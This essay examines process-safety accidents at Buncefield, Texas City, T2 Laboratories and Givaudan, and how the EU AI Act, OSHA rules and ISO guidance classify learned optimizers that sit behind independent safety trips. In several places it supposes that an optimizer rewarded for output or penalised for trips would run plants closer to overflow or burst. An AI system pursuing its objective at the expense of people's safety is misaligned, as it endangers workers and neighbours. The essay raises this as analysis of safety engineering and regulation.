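On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began filling Tank 912 with petrol at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. Just after three the next morning, the tank's level gauge stuck. According to *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority (the two agencies that regulate major hazards in England and Wales), the control room reading stopped changing while the level kept rising. Three alarms took their signal from the same gauge, so none could sound. The supervisors normally relied on those alarms to tell them when to stop filling, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows on the only screen.

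A separate high-level switch should then have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it didn't, and at 5:37 a.m. petrol began to spill from vents in the roof. In the still air, the vapor spread into a cloud about 360 meters across. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, which started a firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire engulfed over 20 tanks and burned for five days. The walls around the tanks, which should have held any spill, leaked at their joints and pipe openings, so fuel and firefighting foam reached the groundwater. Courts later ordered five companies to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to *Buncefield response*, a page by Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

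When the tank's floating deck rose high enough, it lifted a hanging weight, which raised a magnet in the switch and set off the alarm and shutdown. A lever let technicians test this circuit without filling the tank. The switch was ready for use when the lever was horizontal, and lifting the lever imitated a full tank. The same model could also be installed to detect low levels, in which case technicians tested it by lowering the lever. On Tank 912, the lower position had no use and disabled the switch. A padlock should have held the lever horizontal between tests.

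Nobody fitted the padlock. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not explained its purpose, and the installers at Motherwell Control Systems apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering. Without the padlock, the lever could fall after a test, or a technician could leave it down. The test did not reveal the problem, because lifting the lever did set off the alarm. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) notes that maintenance tests showed the switch was working, while operating staff said it was not.

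The lever was also new. According to the JRC, the European Commission's research center, the tank's original switch, from the early 1980s, was a type that technicians could not check. Being able to test a safety device is normally an improvement, but here the lever that made testing possible introduced the fault.

The formula λT/2 for a trip's failure probability assumes that the device works perfectly just after a test. At Buncefield, testing disabled the switch. If technicians leave its lever down after one test in five, the switch is out of action a fifth of the time, whether they test it monthly or yearly. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal, which removes the fault no matter who does the test.

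The gauge was much less reliable than a risk analyst would normally assume. It had stuck 14 times in the 102 days since the tank returned to service, or about 50 times a year, while IEC 61511 lets an analyst assume about one dangerous control failure in ten years. A stuck gauge leads to an overflow only if the tank is filling and nobody stops it in time, so the switch faced far fewer than 50 demands a year, though nobody knew how many. The 14 failures were not in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. One supervisor was worried enough to ask for a second high-level switch.

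The bounding argument requires the trip to act, and here it didn't. No control program could have put the lever back, but the way people ran the depot determined how much the disabled switch mattered. Throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and space in the tanks was short. Supervisors sometimes let the level pass the "high" alarm, and occasionally the "high-high" alarm above it, which left only the switch to prevent an overflow. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose by 64%, from 550 to 900 cubic meters an hour, without the supervisors' knowledge. A working switch would have stopped the flow at either rate, so the increase mattered only because the switch was disabled. An optimizer rewarded for using all the tank space would also have run the tanks closer to overflowing.

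The board that investigated the explosion mainly emphasized keeping fuel inside the tank. Its *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* call for high-integrity systems to do this, and the bounding argument would lead to the same remedy.

### Texas City: relief valves that opened into an undersized drum

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a 52-meter distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The final investigation report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reconstructs the morning from control-system data. From 9:51 a.m. to 12:59 p.m., the operators pumped liquid into the tower while almost none flowed out, because they had shut the outlet valve. Shortly after 1 p.m., the liquid was 48 meters deep, but the control room's screen showed a level of 2.4 meters and falling.

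The level transmitter covered only the bottom 2.7 meters of the tower. It measured the level by the buoyant force on a displacer, a body that hangs in the liquid. Once the displacer is fully submerged, adding liquid no longer changes the reading, but heating the liquid lowers it, because warm liquid is less dense and provides less buoyancy. So the reading fell as the tower filled and warmed up, and the operators had seen the level drop during earlier startups.

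| Layer | What it did |
|---|---|
| First high-level alarm, at 2.3 m | Sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on; operators often filled the tower past it |
| Second high-level alarm, at 2.4 m | Never sounded |
| Sight glass for checking the level by eye | Had been too dirty to read for several years |
| Automatic trip on high level | Did not exist |
| Three relief valves | All opened, and the tower did not burst |
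| Blowdown drum, to collect what the relief valves released | Filled up and overflowed through its stack |
| High-level alarm on the drum | Did not sound before the explosion |
| Flare | Not connected to the drum |

The relief valves opened within 18 seconds of each other, at about 1:14 p.m. In six minutes they released 196,500 liters of flammable liquid into a drum and stack with a combined capacity of 86,200 liters. Some of it drained into the sewer, and 28,700 liters erupted from the top of the stack, which was open to the air. A diesel truck idling about eight meters from the drum probably ignited the vapor. The explosion killed fifteen contract workers in and around nearby office trailers and injured 180 people. Losses exceeded $1.5 billion. The company had put the trailers there because it was convenient for work on another unit. The nearest trailer was 37 meters from the unit that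 was starting up, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*.

The relief valves kept the tower from bursting, but the harm occurred at the trailers instead, and 15 people died. The condition that the safe states exclude all the harm did not hold. If "safe" means only that the tower is intact, the plant counts as safe throughout the accident.

This mistake can cause a large error in a risk estimate. The example reactor's relief valve has to open about once in 20,000 years after a cooling-pump failure, and the estimate of one burst in two million years is based on the valve working 99 times out of 100. If the valve discharged through an open stack beside an office instead of to a flare, the burst estimate would be the same, but people would face a flammable cloud about once in 20,000 years. The valve would give them almost none of the hundredfold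 protection included in the calculation.

The operators had a reason to keep the liquid level in the tower high. If too little liquid flowed from the tower to the furnace that heated it, a low-flow trip would shut down the furnace and interrupt the startup. A high level would not cause a trip, so they stayed well clear of low flow at the risk of too high a level, as an optimizer penalized for trips might.

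Better control could probably have prevented the overflow. Liquid entered at about 20,000 barrels a day, which comes to 415,000 liters in three hours and eight minutes, or 70% of the tower's volume. A faulty meter showed some liquid leaving, but subtracting that flow still left more than half the tower's volume unaccounted for. The board operator's screen showed the flow out of the unit but not the flow in, and his training had not covered this kind of calculation, which a program could have done every second.

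Defenders of the bounding argument can point to equipment that would have worked regardless of who was running the tower. A high-level trip could have stopped the feed, and a large enough drum connected to a flare could have contained the liquid and burned the vapor. The refinery had several chances to install a flare connection. In 2002, engineers designing a flare line for a neighboring unit asked whether to make it big enough for this one too. The refinery kept the smaller line, which saved $150,000. Reducing the chance of a $1.5 billion loss by one in 10,000 is worth the same amount, although connecting the unit would have had further costs.

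Industry guidance had the same gap. The American Petroleum Institute's guide to pressure relief covered 16 causes of overpressure but not overfilling a vessel, so a company that followed it carefully could have missed the hazard. According to the CSB, the institute corrected this in a 2014 edition, which also requires safer alternatives to open stacks where a vapor cloud could explode.

### T2 Laboratories: relief sized for a normal day

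T2 Laboratories, a small manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, made a gasoline additive in batches. In the first step, molten sodium reacted with an organic compound, giving off hydrogen and heat. Water boiling in a jacket around the reactor removed the heat. On 19 December 2007, during the 175th batch, the cooling failed. The CSB could not establish which part had broken (*T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction*, 2009), but several single faults could have caused the failure, and T2 had no backup water that the operator could use immediately. At 1:23 p.m. a worker phoned the owners to report a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor exploded with a force equal to about 640 kg of TNT. Four people died, including one of the owners, and 32 were injured, most of them at neighboring businesses.

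The reactor's relief device was a bursting disc on a pipe about 10 cm wide. The disc would tear at 28 bar, below the vessel's rated pressure of 41 bar. Employees said the owner who chose the disc had sized it for the most hydrogen he expected in normal operation.

A relief device stops the pressure from rising only if it releases gas and vapor as fast as the contents produce them. If the contents produce W kilograms a second, and each square meter of opening can pass G kilograms a second, the opening needs an area of

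A = W/G

Engineers can calculate G fairly well from the pressure and the properties of the fluid, but W depends on what they think could go wrong. As a rough rule, many reactions double in speed with every 10 °C rise in temperature. If gas production follows the same rule, a batch 60 °C hotter than the designer assumed produces 2⁶ = 64 times as much gas and needs a pipe eight times as wide.

Once a second reaction began at T2, no rupture disc set at 28 bar, however large, was likely to save the reactor. In laboratory tests for the CSB, the intended reaction began to run away at about 177 °C. Above 199 °C, the sodium started to react with the solvent, and the pressure in the test cell rose by about 37 bar a second. At that rate, the pressure would rise from the disc's 28-bar setting to the vessel's rated 41 bar in about 0.4 seconds.

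The same 10 cm disc would probably have been enough if it had been set to tear at 5 bar, because it would have opened during the first reaction. At the lower pressure the solvent would have boiled, and the escaping vapor would have carried away heat and some of the reactants before the second reaction could start. But a designer who didn't know about the second reaction would have had no reason to choose 5 bar over 28.

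The owners probably didn't know about the second reaction. One of them had run about 110 test batches in a one-liter glass reactor without seeing any extreme behavior, but his tests never went above 193 °C, about 6 °C below the temperature at which the second reaction appeared. The small reactor also needed no cooling. The production reactor held about 9,300 liters, and a vessel that size has only 1/21 as much surface per liter for losing heat as a one-liter vessel of the same shape.

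The company could not learn much from its record either. It had made 174 batches without a burst, which shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of a burst was below about 1.7% per batch (three divided by 174). At three batches a week, a rate at that limit would mean two or three explosions a year. There had also been warnings when three of the first ten batches heated up unexpectedly, and T2 responded by adjusting the recipe. In 2005 it made the batches a third larger, with no record of any new analysis. An optimizer rewarded for output would make the same change if it controlled batch size.

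The condition that protection acts in time was not met. Unreacted feed that builds up while the example reactor runs cold could overwhelm its relief valve in the same way. If the valve can pass 3 kg of vapor a second and the feed produces 6 kg, the pressure keeps rising even with the valve fully open. The valve's failure probability is then 1 instead of 0.01, even though the valve would pass a workshop inspection.

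### Givaudan, 2024: the right command and a closed valve

The most recent of the four cases resembles T2. On 12 November 2024, a reactor making caramel coloring exploded at a Givaudan plant in Louisville, Kentucky. The explosion killed two employees, seriously injured three and caused about $40 million in damage. The CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) traces it to a valve on the reactor's vent pipe. At 2:39 p.m. the valve was closed, although the control system was sending it a signal to open fully.

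The vent normally let out water vapor, which carried heat away. With the vent shut, the reactor got hotter, and the sugar in the mixture broke down faster, producing carbon dioxide and more heat. The control system kept heating the reactor for about eight minutes before cooling water began to flow. A bursting disc and relief valve then opened as designed, at about 5 bar, but the sugar produced gas faster than they could release it. The pressure had passed 16 bar, more than three times the vessel's limit, when the reactor burst at 2:57. The relief system would have had to be four times larger to prevent this.

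Managers at the plant had not known that the sugar could react so violently. Tests in 2012 had revealed a similar danger in another of the plant's products, but the plant had lost that knowledge by the time engineers installed this reactor in 2021. The last protection layer was a written instruction to evacuate if the pressure or temperature passed a safe limit. There was no alarm for those limits and training was poor, so people stayed to look for the fault. The two who died were in a control room 12 meters from the reactor.

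This accident is good evidence for part of the bounding argument. The operators followed their batch instructions, the ingredients were normal, and the control system sent the vent valve the right command, which a smarter controller would also have sent. The CSB could not determine why the valve stayed closed, because the explosion damaged some of its parts and investigators never found another part. Better decisions were possible only about heating and cooling, and it isn't clear that immediate cooling would have been enough.

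An explosion occurred at Optima Belle in West Virginia in 2020 after the company dried a chemical without making sure that the dryer's cooling and relief systems could cope if the chemical decomposed, according to The Chemical Engineer's *CSB releases final report on fatal 2020 explosion at Optima Belle*.

At T2 and Givaudan, the cooling system and the relief device were separate hardware, but their designers misunderstood the chemistry in the same way. Counting them as independent layers would have overstated the protection, and inspecting the wiring or the valves would not have revealed the mistake. An optimizer trained on a simulator with the same mistake would not learn that a hotter or larger batch could be dangerous.

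### An intrusion into a safety system

The fifth condition, that the control side cannot alter the trip, played no part in these accidents. In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers responded to a fault by shutting the plant down safely. The separation was weaker than the plant's owners had thought. The fail-safe design worked, but this shutdown does not prove that it would work every time.

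### What a different controller could have changed

In each of the four accidents, an equipment change would probably have prevented the worst harm regardless of the controller. The last column of the table addresses whether better operation could have prevented that harm with the existing equipment.

| Accident | Condition that failed | Equipment change | Better operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buncefield | The trip acts | A pin to stop the lever from dropping | Compare the gauge with the volume delivered, although supervisors lacked the flow data for this pipeline |
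| Texas City | The safe states exclude all the harm | A high-level trip, or a larger drum with a flare | Compare flow in with flow out, and open the outlet valve earlier |
| T2 | Protection acts in time | A disc that opens at 5 bar | Probably nothing once the cooling had failed |
| Givaudan | Protection acts in time | A relief system four times larger | Possibly, start cooling as soon as the vent closed |

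The equipment column supports the bounding argument, and the pin would have cost very little, but somebody has to know that the change is needed. T2 and Givaudan did not know about the reactions that destroyed their reactors, and nobody at Buncefield understood the padlock. BP had been warned about its open stacks but put off replacing them. Until an owner finds and fixes such a gap, the way the plant is run affects how soon an accident happens. BP had started up its tower 19 times in five years, mostly without following the written procedure, before the startup that killed 15 people. A controller that compared the flows might have operated safely for years with the same inadequate drum, while one that ran the tower harder could have overfilled it sooner.

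### The selection problem

Accident reports are a poor guide to how often protection fails, because investigators usually write them only after it has failed. If 10,000 reactors like the example each had one demand on the trip per century, there would be 100 demands a year in total. The trips would fail on one demand every two years, and the relief valves would handle 99 out of 100 of those failures, so one vessel would burst about every 200 years. In that time the two devices would have handled 19,999 other demands, none of them described in an accident report. If the trips were ten times less reliable, a vessel would burst every 20 years, but each report would still describe one failed trip and one failed relief valve.

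So these accidents can disprove the claim that independent protection always limits the harm, but they can't show that it fails often. Estimates of how often it fails have to come from test records like Norway's.

The four cases are also weak evidence of which kinds of failure are most common. None of them involved the random breakdown of the last layer that λT/2 describes. A test had disabled one last layer, and the other three were too small or opened too late for what reached them. This might be because the formula leaves out most of the danger, or because investigators and teachers prefer cases with an interesting design flaw to cases in which a valve seized.

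Texas City is unusual because the CSB also looked for earlier events at the same blowdown drum. It found eight serious ones between 1994 and 2004, two involving fires and six in which the drum released flammable vapor at or near ground level. One began with another overfilled tower in the same unit. The refinery had investigated only three of the eight. Nobody outside the refinery would have counted these events if the ninth, in 2005, had not killed 15 people. Eight events without a death are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, that nearly one in three such events would be fatal, yet an owner who looked only at deaths would have seen a perfect record until 2005.

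The number of deaths depends heavily on luck. Buncefield exploded early on a Sunday, when the neighboring industrial estate was quiet. At T2, the blast destroyed a trucking company's office about 75 meters from the reactor, shortly after the staff had left early for the holidays. The same failures of protection could have killed many more people on a weekday morning.

Successful trips rarely become public. After Texas City, the American Petroleum Institute created a standard with four tiers of process safety indicators. According to the CSB, the upper two tiers, which cover actual releases, are suitable for national reporting, while the lower two are for use inside each plant. Demands on safety systems belong to the third tier, so a plant can have a good record of how often its trips act that outsiders won't see.

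People and conventional controllers ran all four plants, without a learned optimizer, so the accidents provide no direct evidence on whether an optimizer would cause more or fewer demands. The comparisons with optimizers in this section rest on shared incentives, such as avoiding a furnace trip or making larger batches, and an optimizer with a different objective or tighter limits might not behave that way.

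An optimizer's part in an accident could also be hard to recognize afterward. At Texas City, investigators could follow the operators' actions to the second because the control system's data survived. At T2, the fire destroyed the records of later batches. At Givaudan, the company had not clearly recorded which product each reactor made each day, so investigators had to identify earlier batches from the process data. To tell whether an optimizer contributed to an accident, investigators would need records of its inputs and commands. The plant's owner would have to store these records safe from an explosion and keep them long enough to show whether the optimizer had been moving the plant toward the accident for months.

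## How the law classifies an optimizer behind independent protection

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to manage the risks, document the system, make it keep logs and report serious incidents. For industrial equipment, the classification depends mostly on whether the system is a "safety component", so European lawmakers have had to consider whether an optimizer with a trip behind it is one. They rewrote the definition in July 2026, but it still doesn't give a clear answer.

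### The definition before and after July 2026

Under the original definition, a component qualified if it "fulfils a safety function" or if its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A program that closes the example reactor's feed valve on high pressure passes the first test, while an optimizer that just tries to save energy can qualify only under the second.

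The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept both tests but narrowed the first. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. It also added three paragraphs to Article 6, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Two of them matter for optimizers. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimization, automation and similar purposes. Paragraph 1b brings back any system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.

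Paragraph 1b does not mention property, although the definition still does. An optimizer that could wreck an unattended compressor but not hurt anyone seems to be included by the definition but excluded by paragraph 1a.

Vendors have some control over the first test, because the Act takes a system's intended purpose partly from the provider's sales material, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Advertising the reactor's optimizer as a way to prevent overpressure would probably give it a safety function. If the company advertised only lower steam use, the optimizer's classification would depend on the second test.

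### Whether the reactor's optimizer endangers anyone

Suppose the optimizer malfunctions and drives the pressure up once every ten years. With the failure probabilities used earlier, the trip has to act about once every 100 years, and the vessel bursts about once every two million years.

The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it sets no probability above which a failure "endangers" people. One lawyer could argue that a burst every two million years is too unlikely to count, and another that a reactor is already dangerous once its pressure reaches the trip limit.

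The argument for leaving the optimizer out is that its malfunction ends in a shutdown, and people get hurt only if other equipment also fails. If every such chain of failures counted, paragraph 1a would exclude almost no refinery control program, since most control errors can hurt somebody once enough safeguards have failed.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a program that optimizes combustion in a household gas appliance. The program is a safety component if the appliance's design lets a malfunction lead to carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. This implies that a different design, perhaps with an independent gas shutoff, could take the program out of the category.

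In the part of the draft on critical infrastructure, the European Commission goes further and tells assessors to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. As an example, it excludes a program that forecasts demand to optimize an electricity grid, because "the core safety functions are handled separately". This reasoning is close to the bounding argument, although a demand forecast is much further from causing harm than a program that writes a reactor's setpoints.

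The argument for including the optimizer starts from the word "endangers", which does not require that harm be likely. The European Commission interprets endangerment as an increase in hazard, and intends the second test to catch AI that controls or influences hazardous processes and may create or amplify risks. The reactor's optimizer fits that description. If it malfunctions once in ten years, the estimated rate of bursts is double the rate from cooling failures alone. The law also requires overpressure protection on vessels like this one. If that protection were enough to exclude the optimizer, paragraph 1b would almost never apply to pressure equipment.

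One of the draft's road traffic examples also favors classifying such an optimizer as high-risk. The European Commission counts a program that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not one that only analyzes traffic flow. Traffic signals normally have a separate monitor that prevents conflicting green lights, so the program that adjusts them would normally have independent protection too. The Commission seems to have been more concerned with what the program can control than with whether it has that protection.

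The argument for exclusion fails for hazards that the trip does not cover. With the old lower limit of 85 °C, a faulty optimizer could cool the reactor until enough unreacted feed had built up to push the pressure past 16 bar, even if the trip worked. An owner relying on the exclusion would therefore have to show that the protection covers every dangerous state the optimizer can reach.

It is harder to say whether an optimizer has malfunctioned when it works as its designers intended. Suppose its objective doesn't include corrosion, and it holds the reactor at 95 °C because that is profitable, which makes the wall corrode five times as fast. The European Commission's list of possible malfunctions includes incorrect outputs and drift, which doesn't obviously cover this case. But the Commission also says that a program that optimizes crop spraying without adequately accounting for people nearby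 may be a safety component. By analogy, leaving corrosion out of the objective could count as a malfunction.

The recitals, which explain a law's purpose, do not settle the matter. Recital 7 of the amending regulation explains the narrower safety-function test without mentioning independent protection. Recital 55 of the original Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people. This favors leaving optimizers out, but a recital cannot override paragraph 1b.

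The European Commission's guidelines can't settle it either. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also published the draft in May, before the definition changed. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of 2026.

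### Which plants the Act reaches, and when

An optimizer can become high-risk by two routes. The first is Annex III, a closed list of uses that includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The draft guidelines interpret these sectors as follows:

| Plant in the EU | In a listed sector? |
|---|---|
| Drinking-water works | Yes |
| Natural gas treatment plant, like Aramco's at Fadhili | Yes |
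| Plant that liquefies natural gas, like Oman LNG's | Yes |
| District heating plant | Yes |
| Power station | Yes, except for the nuclear parts |
| Oil refinery | No |
| Chemical plant, like Evonik's at Marl | No |

A gas treatment plant and an oil refinery can have very similar hazards, but the list is based on essential services rather than the danger to workers and neighbors. Under the draft, a system in a listed sector is covered only if the company using it is one that its government has designated as a "critical entity". The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same system falls outside the list when a company without that designation uses it.

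The European Commission's draft also seems to conflict with paragraph 1b. For critical infrastructure, the draft counts only systems that perform a safety function as safety components, and excludes those that merely optimize cost or efficiency. It therefore excludes the optimizer that slowly cuts the dose of corrosion inhibitor at a waterworks, even though no trip stops the lead from reaching people's taps. Under paragraph 1b that optimizer is almost certainly a safety component, at least if cutting the dose too far counts as a malfunction. The Commission can reply that Annex III covers only systems "intended to be used as" safety components, and that nobody intended this one to protect anything.

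The second route to high-risk classification is through a product, and it can apply to chemical plants and refineries. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU safety laws and needs a third-party assessment. Those laws cover pressure equipment, and a vessel with a design pressure of 16 bar and flammable contents would need such an assessment unless it was very small. If a manufacturer sold the reactor with the optimizer built in, the optimizer's classification would then depend on whether its failure endangers anyone.

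Owners buy most plant optimizers separately and run them on the control system, perhaps across forty vessels from ten manufacturers. The European Commission says that add-ons and remote services can count as components, so selling the software separately doesn't by itself exempt it from the high-risk rules. But it isn't clear that such an optimizer is part of any one vessel, and EU pressure-equipment law does not treat a plant assembled on site by its user as a single product. Many optimizers in refineries and chemical plants may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, regardless of what lawyers decide about the trip.

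The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The July regulation also moved machinery into a group of products that the Act mostly leaves to their own safety laws. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers wanted to avoid overlaps between the two sets of rules.

Systems already in service on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private waterworks that installed an optimizer in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for years. Weekly retraining can change the optimizer's policy completely while leaving the software the same, so operators may face expensive disputes over whether it counts as a significant change in design.

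Chemical plants and refineries that fall outside the AI Act still have to follow other safety law. The EU's Seveso III directive covers sites with large quantities of dangerous substances and requires their operators to have procedures for managing modifications, whether or not they involve AI.

### Review of every change in the United States

The main American rule for worker safety at such plants, the process safety standard (29 CFR 1910.119), is also about changes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued it in 1992. It covers processes with more than a set quantity of certain hazardous chemicals. For most flammable liquids and gases, that quantity is 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes).

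Before changing a covered process's chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must consider the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety and health. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the same specification as the old one. An owner installing the reactor's optimizer could cite the trip and relief valve as reasons to approve the project, but not as reasons to skip the review. Under the EU's classification, the same owner may be able to stop the assessment after establishing that the optimizer is not a safety component.

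OSHA's non-mandatory guidance on the rule lists computer program revisions as changes to equipment. It also lists changes in operating conditions to improve yield as changes in technology, and improving yield is an optimizer's purpose. If every retraining counted as a change, weekly retraining would require 52 reviews a year. An owner could reasonably try to avoid this with a single review that covers the range of permitted setpoints and the tests each new version must pass.

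The rule requires employers to document safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature and pressure. A known weakness of this approach is that plants do not normally review each move within those limits. If the documented range for the reactor is 85 to 95 °C, the optimizer can settle at 95 °C without a new review, and the wall corrodes faster than the inspectors expect. The review protects people from this only if somebody considered beforehand how years of operation at the edge of the range would affect the steel.

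### AI outside the safety function

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, makes a distinction that the European definition lacks. Level C is for AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly. Level D, where Flehmig and colleagues placed their hydrogen system, is for AI that does not affect a safety function. The reactor's optimizer fits level C better because it can change how often the trip has to act and how much pressure the vessel gains afterward. To place it at level D, the owner would have to examine its behavior and show that it is controlled well enough to prevent such effects.

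The report is guidance, so nobody can certify an optimizer against it. A three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements and worked examples. It was still in draft in 2025.

### The dispute over the narrower definition

The official case for the amendment, in Recital 7 of the European Parliament and Council's regulation, is that the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply and risked classifying more systems as high-risk than their dangers justified. This is a reasonable concern. A refinery may have hundreds of control loops, and if tuning one with machine learning triggered the full set of duties, engineers would have a reason to keep older and possibly worse controllers. Some optimizers also make a plant steadier and reduce the demands on its trips.

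The amendment met resistance during the negotiations. In April 2026, the Council of the European Union (2026) recorded a lack of support among governments when it discussed two of Parliament's proposals. One was the changes to Article 6, and the other was a plan to move all the product laws into the group that the Act mostly leaves alone. The final law changed Article 6 but moved only the machinery law into that group.

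The best argument against relying on the narrower definition is that a provider has to classify its system before selling it. At that point, the provider may not know whether the customer's trip has a failure probability of 0.005 or 0.05, whether the trip's limit suits the reactor, or whether anybody will leave the trip bypassed for a month. If the provider assumes that independent protection works, the optimizer stays exempt even where the protection has degraded.

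High-risk systems must keep logs, and their providers must report serious incidents, even those the system contributed to only indirectly. The Act imposes neither duty for an exempt optimizer, so after an accident investigators would depend on whatever records the owner chose to keep.

Supporters of the amendment can answer that such duties fit better in plant safety law, because the owner knows the trips better than the vendor, who doesn't know them at all. The owner would then keep the optimizer's logs and compare the demands on each trip with the number its designers assumed. Plant safety law would also cover the refineries and chemical plants that Annex III leaves out.
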